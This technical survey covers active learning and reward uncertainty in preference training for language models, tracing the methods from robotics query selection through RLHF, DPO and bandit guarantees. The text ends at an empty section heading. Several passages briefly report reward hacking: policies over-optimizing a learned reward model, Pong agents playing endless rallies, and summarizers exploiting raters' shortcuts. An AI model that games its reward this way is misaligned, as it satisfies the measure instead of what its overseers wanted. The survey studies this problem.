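# Active learning and reward uncertainty in language-model preference training since 2023

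## Preference comparisons, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons, also called queries, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones raters chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

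A comparison takes a person's time and yields at most one bit of information, so it matters which comparisons people are asked to make. In active learning, the current model is used to choose which examples people label next. This usually requires an estimate of where the learned preferences are still unreliable, which researchers call reward uncertainty. Roboticists used both ideas before 2023, and a growing number of papers have since applied them to language models.

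### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers begin with a model that already predicts text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

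Developers therefore gather comparisons in the next stage by drawing prompts from a corpus, generating two responses to each, and asking a rater to choose. One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the longer answer. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been accuracy, caution or length.

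From many such labels developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. It is usually a language model with its final output layer removed and a small component, called a head, put in its place to output a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it assumes

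P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training then minimizes the average over all labelled comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l the one the rater passed over. Only differences enter this loss. Adding ten points to every reward changes nothing, so a raw score has no meaning until there is another score to set beside it.

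In the last stage developers train the language model, which they call the policy and write as π, to produce responses with high rewards. They do not maximize reward alone. The objective is

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization, which samples responses, scores them with the reward model and raises the probability of the high-scoring ones in small steps. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen labels only for certain kinds of response. Far from those, its scores can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimization.

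### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. For any reward function, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

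r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. If training has doubled the probability of a response, its implicit reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. Before training, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every predicted preference is 0.5. The implicit reward therefore gives an active learning rule no basis for choosing which responses to label until the model has been trained on some labels.

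### When the comparisons are collected

Developers can gather all their comparisons before training or gather them as training proceeds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, define three arrangements:

- In offline collection, the starting model generates every response pair. Developers then fit one reward model and optimize the policy against it.
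- In periodic collection, developers stop at intervals, train a new reward model and policy on everything gathered so far, and use the new policy to generate the next round of responses.
- In online collection, both models receive a small update after every batch.

Each batch in that paper has 64 prompts, and the periodic version retrains every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. According to Asghari and colleagues, shorter periods help more, but each one requires training new models from scratch, and the computation soon becomes burdensome. Their online version avoids retraining from scratch by updating the existing models. Most implementations still collect data offline, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

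Periodic and online collection give raters on-policy responses, meaning responses from the current version of the model. The labels therefore cover the kind of text the model now produces, where the reward model's accuracy matters most. This benefit comes from the timing of collection and requires no estimate of uncertainty. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the distinction between timing and uncertainty explicit with a "greedy" online procedure that draws prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from the current policy, without favouring comparisons whose outcome is in doubt. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use "passive exploration" for the standard practice of sampling both responses directly from the language model.

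An experiment that compares an active, online method with an offline baseline mixes the effect of choosing comparisons with the effect of collecting them during training. To isolate the value of choosing, researchers need a baseline that collects comparisons at the same times but selects prompts and response pairs at random.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A reward model may predict a preference of 0.5 because raters are split or because it was trained on too little data. More labels would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, but they do not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from raters who disagree or choose inconsistently.

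A single reward model gives one probability per comparison and cannot separate the two. The common remedy is an ensemble: several reward models, or several output heads on one model, that fit the same labels from different random starting points. Where the labels settle the matter the members should agree, and where they do not the members are free to differ. Suppose an ensemble of four gives these probabilities that the first response in a pair will win:

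| | Four members | Mean | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The split follows a standard identity, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies to preference labels. The total variance of the label equals the variance of the members' probabilities p plus the average of p(1 − p). For pair B, every member predicts a fairly one-sided outcome, with p(1 − p) equal to 0.09, and their disagreement about which side will win adds the other 0.16. Dwaracherla and colleagues calculate the variance between members by dividing by the number of members minus one, which would raise 0.16 to 0.21 but leave the order of the pairs unchanged.

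Suppose a rater labels each pair once and chooses the first response both times. For pair A, all four members gave that outcome the same probability, so the label gives no reason to favour one member over another, and the prediction stays at 0.5. For pair B, the members that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as those that predicted 0.1, and reweighting them accordingly moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.82. Only a label for pair B is therefore likely to be informative, although the average prediction was the same for both pairs.

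Asghari and colleagues give examples of both kinds of pair. One prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich foods expresses a negative or a positive sentiment. Among sixteen candidate responses, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rater would be choosing between two wordings of the same answer. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers. The reward model in these examples had not yet received any labels, so the variance could reflect only how differently the network represented the two responses. As the model receives more labels, the variance comes to depend on what those labels leave uncertain.

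Ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the members differ where data are scarce. If four members all predict 0.5, the variance is zero whether they have learned that raters split evenly or share the same gap in their training. Designers therefore try to keep the members different. One technique in *RewardUQ* penalizes each head for moving far from its own random initial values. Dwaracherla and colleagues use an epistemic neural network, which has an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions; in practice, theirs is an ensemble of ten small heads.

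Researchers also disagree about where to put aleatoric uncertainty in the model. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives each response one true reward and puts all the randomness in the rater's choice. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) treats the reward itself as a distribution, and estimates aleatoric uncertainty from its spread and epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among several such models. The noise can be large under either approach. In the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues built from human preference data, two labels for the same query agreed only about 62% of the time. If every query were equally noisy, raters would be splitting roughly 75 to 25. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this noise to differences between raters, since one person would seldom contradict himself on the same query.

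### The active-learning loop

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe an active-learning loop that most later work resembles. In each round, they draw a large random set of prompts and generate a pair of responses to each with the latest version of the model. An acquisition rule, the formula that decides what raters see, then scores every candidate. The highest-scoring batch is labelled, and they train the model again on all the comparisons collected so far. The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out.

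The loop needs fewer labels but more computation. In ordinary active learning, the unlabelled examples already exist and the rule only has to score them. Here, the model usually has to write both responses before the rule can score them, and most of those responses never reach a rater. Muldrew and colleagues also restart training from the original weights in every round. They justify this by assuming that labels cost more than retraining, which is reasonable for their models of about a billion parameters but less obviously so for much larger ones.

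An acquisition rule can select the prompt, the response pair or the rater. Most work on language models concerns the first two. Muldrew and colleagues rank prompts by how varied the model's responses to them are, then rank pairs by the gap in implicit reward. Asghari and colleagues take prompts in random order and choose only the pair, leaving the choice of prompts to future work. Pairs can also be chosen on criteria besides uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes how easily a person can answer the query and how long the query takes to produce, since a live rater may not be willing to wait for an elaborate search to finish.

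Choosing which rater labels a comparison makes sense if raters differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a number specific to each rater. With a gap of 1, a rater whose multiplier is 3 picks the better response 95% of the time, and one whose multiplier is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. Sending hard comparisons to the first rater would then reduce the number of labels needed. But the model assumes that both raters are trying to report the same underlying preference. If they hold different values, choosing the "reliable" rater means favoring that rater's preferences over the other's.

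### Two uses for the same estimate

Reward uncertainty helps researchers decide what to label, and it can also help them decide how far to trust a score during policy training. A response with an uncertain reward is a good candidate for labelling but a poor target for optimization. One common scheme, which Liu and colleagues describe, replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is the uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose one response scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 2.0, and another scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With λ = 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.0 and 2.2, so the policy moves towards the second response.

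A rule for choosing what to label only needs uncertainty estimates that rank the candidates correctly, so doubling every estimate would leave its choices unchanged. A penalty subtracts the uncertainty from the reward, so the size of the estimate matters too. Because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores constant offsets in reward, ensemble members can agree on every comparison and still differ widely in the raw score they give a single response. These differences inflate the penalty but don't affect the variance of the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* counters this with an extra loss term that centres rewards around zero, and suggests that practitioners often overlook this step. Success at saving labels is therefore weak evidence that the same ensemble will restrain over-optimization, and vice versa.

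### Scale and credit

Query efficiency, the performance reached for a given number of labelled comparisons, may be worth little to a large laboratory and matter mainly in academic projects with small budgets. Its value depends on what a label costs and on what the laboratory spends on extra generation and retraining to save it. Laboratories also have substitutes for human raters. Liu and colleagues describe feedback from AI judges, which is much cheaper, and verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematical or coding problem. They still see a role for human comparisons in anchoring the AI judges and in judging qualities such as tone and helpfulness that no program can check.

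Robotics researchers were choosing which comparisons to show people, and tracking uncertainty about the reward they inferred, before anyone applied these methods to chat assistants. How far do the newer papers credit that work, and for which ideas?

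## Active querying before 2023 in robotics and deep reinforcement learning

By the early 2010s, robotics researchers had written programs that selected which robot behaviours a person should judge. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the idea in 2017, when they trained neural networks using human comparisons. OpenAI researchers then applied preference training to language models in three projects, in 2019, 2020 and 2022. They kept the comparisons and the reward model but did not use reward uncertainty to choose which outputs people compared.

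### Early systems

In a typical robotics query, a person judges which of two trajectories is better, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag built one of the first systems to choose such queries, APRIL (active preference learning-based reinforcement learning). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume a reward linear in hand-written features. Christiano and colleagues also cite APRIL for selecting queries by their expected value of information, a criterion they considered better than their own.

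Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also in 2012, assumed that the user had an ideal policy in mind and that the reward of a trajectory was its distance from that policy. They used Bayesian inference to estimate the policy from the user's answers. The user was simulated and followed the same Bayesian model, so the experiments could not show whether real people would fit it. Daniel and colleagues published *Active Reward Learning* in 2014, and Christiano and colleagues name it as the closest precedent for choosing queries by the uncertainty of the reward estimate.

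### Removing volume from a belief

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied active querying to driving. People find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to rate its safety from 1 to 10, so Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), proposes asking them which of two manoeuvres is safer.

The method starts from a simple reward. For a trajectory ξ,

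R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) is a short list of features and w holds one weight for each. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, follow the same formulation and use four features for driving: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading, and distance to other vehicles. Learning what a user wants then means estimating four numbers. Multiplying all of them by the same positive constant leaves the user's preferred trajectory unchanged, so the method considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

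The program keeps a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over the possible weights. It predicts answers with the Bradley-Terry model, so the chance that a user with weights w prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A | w) = σ(w · (φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B))).

When the user answers A, the program multiplies the belief at each w by P(A | w). Weight vectors that predicted the answer keep most of their probability and the others lose most of theirs. Before the program rescales the belief to add up to 1, some of the total has disappeared, and this missing part is the volume removed. The program doesn't know the answer in advance, so it looks for the query whose less useful answer would still remove as much as possible:

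max over ξ_A, ξ_B of min{ E_w[1 − P(A | w)], E_w[1 − P(B | w)] }.

Here E_w is an average over the current belief. If p̄ is the average of P(A | w), the two quantities are 1 − p̄ and p̄, and the smaller one is largest when both are 0.5. The rule therefore favours questions that split the belief evenly, like first asking whether an unknown number between 1 and 100 is above 50.

Sadigh and colleagues synthesized queries instead of picking them from a fixed list. A numerical optimizer adjusted the control inputs of the simulated cars to maximize the volume that the resulting pair of trajectories would remove. Finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the program chooses one query at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh restate the guarantee that this greedy approach removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as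 many queries. Guaranteeing 95% as much volume therefore takes about three times as many queries. Sadigh and colleagues report that, in the driving simulator, their method converged to the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries non-actively or without synthesis.

### Ten queries at a time

Synthesizing a query after every answer was slow, and the user had to wait for each one. Bıyık and Sadigh report averages of 79 seconds per query in the driving simulator and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot.

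Bıyık and Sadigh generate ten queries at once instead. Their program samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, scores each by the uncertainty of the answer, and keeps the top 200. Similar pairs have similar scores, so taking the top ten would mean asking the user nearly the same question ten times. Their most successful remedy, successive elimination, finds the two most similar queries among the 200, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left. Two others group the 200 into clusters and take one query from each.

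With successive elimination, the average time fell to between 3.8 and 5.5 seconds per query. Part of that gain came from sampling trajectories in advance, which Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge favored the batch methods. The drawback of batching is that later queries in a batch cannot be based on the answers to earlier ones. On a simple linear system, the one-at-a-time method learned the weights from the fewest queries, and every batch method beat random sampling. On lunar-landing and ball-tossing tasks, the one-at-a-time method did poorly, perhaps because its optimizer settled on inferior queries.

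Ten people then answered 150 queries in a study of the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable convergence in ball-tossing. The study had no group answering random queries, so it supports the claim that the method works with people at these query counts, but not that selecting queries reduced the number needed.

### Why volume removal can favour identical trajectories

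As with an ensemble, an average prediction of 0.5 can mean that the plausible weight vectors disagree or that they all predict 0.5. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal does not distinguish between these cases. Showing the user the same trajectory twice is a global optimum of the volume removal objective.

They work with a version of the rule that averages over the possible answers instead of taking the worst. For a query Q it maximizes

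1 − Σ_q P̄(q)²,

where P̄(q) is the average probability of answer q under the belief. With two trajectories this equals 2p̄(1 − p̄), which depends only on the average prediction and reaches its maximum at p̄ = 0.5. Two identical trajectories give p̄ = 0.5 exactly.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally plausible, volume removal, which tries to halve the possibilities, might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the user cannot tell apart. Volume removal had still worked in earlier experiments. They attribute this to imperfect optimizers, which tended to stop at a local optimum that was more informative than the global one.

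Their replacement is information gain, an older criterion that David MacKay had applied to data selection in 1992. It measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about w, and they rewrite it as

H(q | Q) − E_w[ H(q | w, Q) ].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a two-way choice with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term is the uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known, averaged over the belief about those weights. It represents the expected difficulty of answering, so subtracting it penalizes questions on which even a user with settled preferences would hesitate.

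A small example shows the difference from volume removal. Suppose the belief consists of four equally likely weight vectors. Pairs A and B below have the same predictions as the two pairs in the earlier ensemble disagreement example, and pair C is new.

| | Predictions of the four weight vectors | Average | Volume removal | Uncertainty about the answer | Expected difficulty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
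| Pair A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pair B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pair C | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Volume removal ranks pairs A and B equally and above pair C, although an answer to pair A would reveal nothing. Information gain ranks pair A last. In the terms used for reward models, the expected difficulty is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the information gain is the epistemic part. Infomax, which later language-model work applies, follows the same logic but uses variance instead of entropy. The two measures usually agree but can order close cases differently, as with pairs B and C, where the variance between predictions is 0.16 and 0.15 respectively.

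Choosing questions by information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and also provides a natural stopping point. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the user's time, the program subtracts it from the information gain and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. This is optimal because earlier answers can, on average, only reduce what a later question adds, so a question that isn't worth asking now would not become worth asking later.

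Bıyık and colleagues tested the information-gain rule on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights. It needed fewer queries than volume removal to learn the weights in every task. Giving the simulated users an "About Equal" option improved volume removal, because two identical trajectories then no longer maximize its objective, but information gain still needed fewer queries. The test conditions were favourable, since the simulated users answered according to the same choice model that the rule uses.

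The study with people provides stronger evidence about how difficult the questions were. Fifteen participants used simulations of driving and ball-tossing, and 12 worked with a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions. The study again had no random condition, so it cannot show how much either rule would have saved over random sampling.

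### Ensemble disagreement in deep reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that nobody could describe with a short list of features. They replaced the linear reward with a neural network that took simulated robots' observations or Atari game screens as input. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better one, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The reward network learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss while the agent continued to train against it. Language-model developers later adopted this combination of comparisons, a learned reward and reinforcement learning.

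Computing a full probability distribution over the weights of such a network was infeasible, so Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three, each trained on a different random resample of the labels. To choose queries, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each member predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This rule would not have selected identical clips, since all three members would predict 0.5 and the variance would be zero.

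The agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks using 700 human labels. The Atari experiments used 5,500 human labels and had more mixed results. A simulated robot learned to perform backflips, which have no ready-made reward function, from 900 queries in less than an hour. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show what query selection contributed.

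In an ablation, Christiano and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time. One version picked queries at random and left everything else unchanged, including the ensemble and the collection of labels throughout training. The runs used simulated labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. They call their selection rule "a crude approximation" and state that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance", but do not explain why. An ensemble of three gives a noisy estimate of variance, and a pair on which its members disagree may show behaviour that matters little to the final policy, but the ablation does not test either explanation.

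The same experiments gave clearer evidence about when to collect labels. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start of training, the reward network learned only part of the true reward and the agents exploited the gaps. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless repetitive rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback needs to be given during training rather than before it.

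"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also estimates the cost of labels. Five thousand Atari comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computation for a training run cost about $25. The paper therefore concludes that further reductions in labelling were already reaching diminishing returns. Halving the labels would have saved about $18 per run. The calculation covers quick judgments of short video clips by non-experts, and the balance could differ for long answers that require expertise to assess.

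### Language models from 2019 to 2022

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) applied this approach to text. For each prompt, raters picked the best of four continuations sampled from a model. The researchers used about 5,000 judgments to steer the style of continuations and 60,000 for summarization. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping irrelevant introductions. Raters liked the results, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting simple heuristics that the raters relied on. Better query selection would do little to fix that problem, because if raters apply the same shortcut to every comparison, the model will learn the shortcut from fewer labels.

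Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters compared pairs of summaries of the same post, drawn from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the post author's own summary. The mix of sources gave the comparisons variety, but the researchers did not use an ensemble to select pairs whose outcome was uncertain.

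For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, mostly from its API customers. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so this format yields many more comparisons for each prompt a rater reads. But the 36 comparisons are not independent, so a complete ranking of nine responses conveys at most about 18 bits.

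All three projects used sampling, not ensemble disagreement, to decide what raters saw. This does not show that the researchers had tested active selection on text and rejected it. Christiano and colleagues' ablation gave reason for caution about active selection, but it concerned games and simulated robots. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested active selection on text in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble did not outperform random sampling.

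### What made robot queries easier to optimize

The successful robotics experiments learned reward functions with few parameters. Bıyık and Sadigh used three features for a car climbing a hill, four for driving and six for landing a spacecraft. Twenty perfectly informative yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough for a fine grid over four weights. The program could also represent the uncertainty about the weights well by sampling a thousand weight vectors after each batch of answers. A language reward model has no such list of features, and an ensemble of a few networks or heads covers very little of the range of reward functions that fit the labels.

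This convenience depended on someone choosing the right features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues write that some methods for learning rewards from demonstrations require a rigid structure, such as a reward linear in preset features, while more flexible methods need tremendous amounts of data. Christiano and colleagues' approach to Atari games was more flexible than Sadigh and colleagues' approach to a driving simulator, and the number of labels rose from tens or hundreds to thousands.

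Each belief in the robotics studies also described a single user. In the driving study, two of the ten participants differed from the rest about collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other accepted some near-misses for the sake of speed. A separate belief for each person can represent these views as different weights. If a language-model developer pooled labels from many raters, these differences would appear as contradictory answers to the same question. An acquisition rule that treated the contradiction as missing data would keep requesting labels for that question.

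Robotics researchers could also construct new queries. A simulator predicts what a car will do under given controls, so an optimizer can search for the two trajectories whose comparison would be most informative. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that this search becomes difficult for robots with complex, high-dimensional controls, and they use demonstrations to narrow the possibilities before asking for comparisons. Text has no similar continuous controls to adjust, so a query can be no more informative than the most informative pair among the sampled responses.

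The robotics sessions ended after tens of queries, or at most a few hundred. Bıyık and Sadigh observe that the first queries are more informative than later ones, so they suggest starting with small batches. Sessions this short fall entirely within the early period, when choosing queries well helps most. OpenAI's summarization projects each collected more than 60,000 comparisons, so active selection would have reduced those totals very little if it helped only with the first hundred labels.

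## Theory of choosing comparisons: bandit guarantees and optimal design

In the driving experiments, the program could track its uncertainty closely because the reward was a weighted sum of four features. Since 2023, theorists have assumed that the reward for language models is also a weighted sum, but of hundreds or thousands of features. A linear reward lets them calculate how uncertain each comparison is and prove how many labels a selection rule needs. The proofs apply to a simplified model of preference training, so their practical value depends on how well that model fits real training.

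### The contextual dueling bandit

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the results of its own choices. In a dueling bandit, it picks two arms and sees which one wins. A contextual dueling bandit adds a context that affects which arm is better. In preference training, the prompt is the context, the two responses are the chosen arms, and the rater's choice is the result.

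The reward is

r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d known numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ* holds the unknown weights. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, suggest removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and using what remains to compute φ. The weights θ* then correspond to that last layer. If z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), the Bradley-Terry chance that the first response wins is σ(z · θ*).

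Researchers judge a learner in several ways. Regret is the total difference, over all T rounds, between the reward of the best response and that of the response the learner chose. It suits a system that learns while serving users, because every poor response affects a user. The suboptimality gap measures only the finished policy. It is the largest difference, over all prompts, between the reward of the best response and that of the policy's response. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, call this gap simple regret and prefer it for building datasets, since asking a labeller to compare two bad responses harms nobody. Query complexity is the number of comparisons that people must label.

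### The confidence-width rule

For a labelled comparison with feature difference z and predicted probability p, the second derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is p(1 − p) z zᵀ. Adding these terms over all the comparisons labelled so far gives the information matrix:

V = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best estimate. A steep rise in some direction means the labels determine the weights precisely in that direction. Each comparison's contribution is scaled by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred. This factor is 0.25 for an even comparison, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, because a label provides little information when its outcome was almost certain.

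With enough labels, the errors in the estimated weights have a covariance close to V⁻¹. The estimated reward gap for a pair with feature difference z therefore has a standard error, or width, of

√(zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

A confidence interval for the gap extends some multiple of this width on either side of the estimate. The confidence-width rule queries the pair with the largest width.

Suppose that responses have only two features, length and formality. Raters have labelled ten pairs that differ only in length, with z = (1, 0), and one pair that differs only in formality, with z = (0, 1). The model predicts a win probability of 0.5 for every pair, so each label contributes 0.25 and V is diagonal with entries 2.5 and 0.25. The width is √(1/2.5) = 0.63 for a length pair and √(1/0.25) = 2 for a formality pair. If the estimated gap is zero, one standard error either way covers win probabilities from 35%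 to 65% for length and from 12% to 88% for formality. The rule therefore selects a formality pair next. If the predictions stay at 0.5, the two widths become equal after nine more formality labels.

The width measures epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. It also avoids the flaw that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal, because two identical responses have z = 0 and therefore zero width.

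D-optimal design, an older statistical criterion, chooses measurements that maximize the determinant of V. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights. In the example, another length label would raise the determinant to 2.75 × 0.25 = 0.69, while another formality label would raise it to 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. D-optimal design therefore also selects formality. The two criteria can still disagree, because of the identity

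det(V + p(1 − p) z zᵀ) = det V · (1 + p(1 − p) zᵀ V⁻¹ z).

When pairs are chosen one at a time, D-optimal design ranks them by squared width multiplied by p(1 − p). Unlike the confidence-width rule, it gives a lower rank to a pair with a large width if the outcome is almost certain.

### Guarantees for choosing prompts and responses

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) gave an early guarantee for actively choosing prompts. Its algorithm, AE-Borda, estimates each response's Borda score, the probability that it would beat a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. Each round, the algorithm calculates upper and lower confidence bounds on these scores and picks the prompt with the largest difference between its highest upper bound and its highest lower bound. It then compares that prompt's response with the highest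 upper bound against a random one.

The proof assumes that the reward and the Borda score both belong to a known family of smooth functions, with a known limit on how sharply they vary. For linear rewards with d features, the suboptimality gap after T labels is at most of order d log T / √T. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as many labels. For a more flexible family, the squared-exponential kernel, d log T becomes (log T)^(d+1). With ten features and 10,000 labels, that term is about 40 billion while √T is 100, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

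Mehta and colleagues give three reasons why AE-Borda does not suit language models. Nearly all random strings of tokens are obviously bad, so comparing a response with one of them would waste a label. Training on one label at a time is inefficient, and memory limits restrict which uncertainty estimates are practical. Their language-model version therefore uses a different, DPO-based procedure, which the theorem does not cover.

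Das and colleagues object to the assumption about Borda scores. When rewards are linear in a set of features, the Borda scores generally are not, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Their algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), assumes only a linear reward, Bradley-Terry choices, and limits on the size of the features and weights. It queries the pair with the largest width across all prompts.

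APO's suboptimality gap also shrinks as 1/√T, but its bound improves on AE-Borda's by replacing a factor of κ with √κ. κ is usually defined as the reciprocal of the smallest p(1 − p) that any pair can have, so it grows as the most one-sided comparison approaches certainty. If reward gaps can reach 5, κ is about 150 and √κ about 12.

### When random prompts can fail

Das and colleagues also prove that labelling random prompts can leave a large suboptimality gap. They construct N prompts with two responses each, a and a′, where a is always better. The feature difference is (1, 0) for all but one prompt and (−1/2, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the reward gap is α/2 for every prompt.

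If random sampling misses the unusual prompt and raters always choose a, the best-fitting weights of length α or less are (α, 0). They give the right answer for the common prompts but predict a gap of −α/2 for the unusual one. The policy chooses a′ there and loses α/2. With α = 2 log(N − 1), this loss occurs with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability is at least 98% and the loss is about 9.2.

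The confidence-width rule would query the unusual prompt by the second label, because only that prompt involves the second feature. One label from each kind of prompt is enough to recover the true weights exactly if both labels favour a.

The failure depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. In the same example, the policy trained with random sampling is right on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, and its average loss is about 0.0009. The proof also requires far fewer labels than prompts, so it does not show that random sampling stays wrong on a fixed set of prompts as the number of labels grows. The example is relevant when a rare kind of prompt has serious consequences, such as a request for a medicine dose, but it is not evidence of how many fewer labels active learning typically needs.

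### Deciding when not to ask

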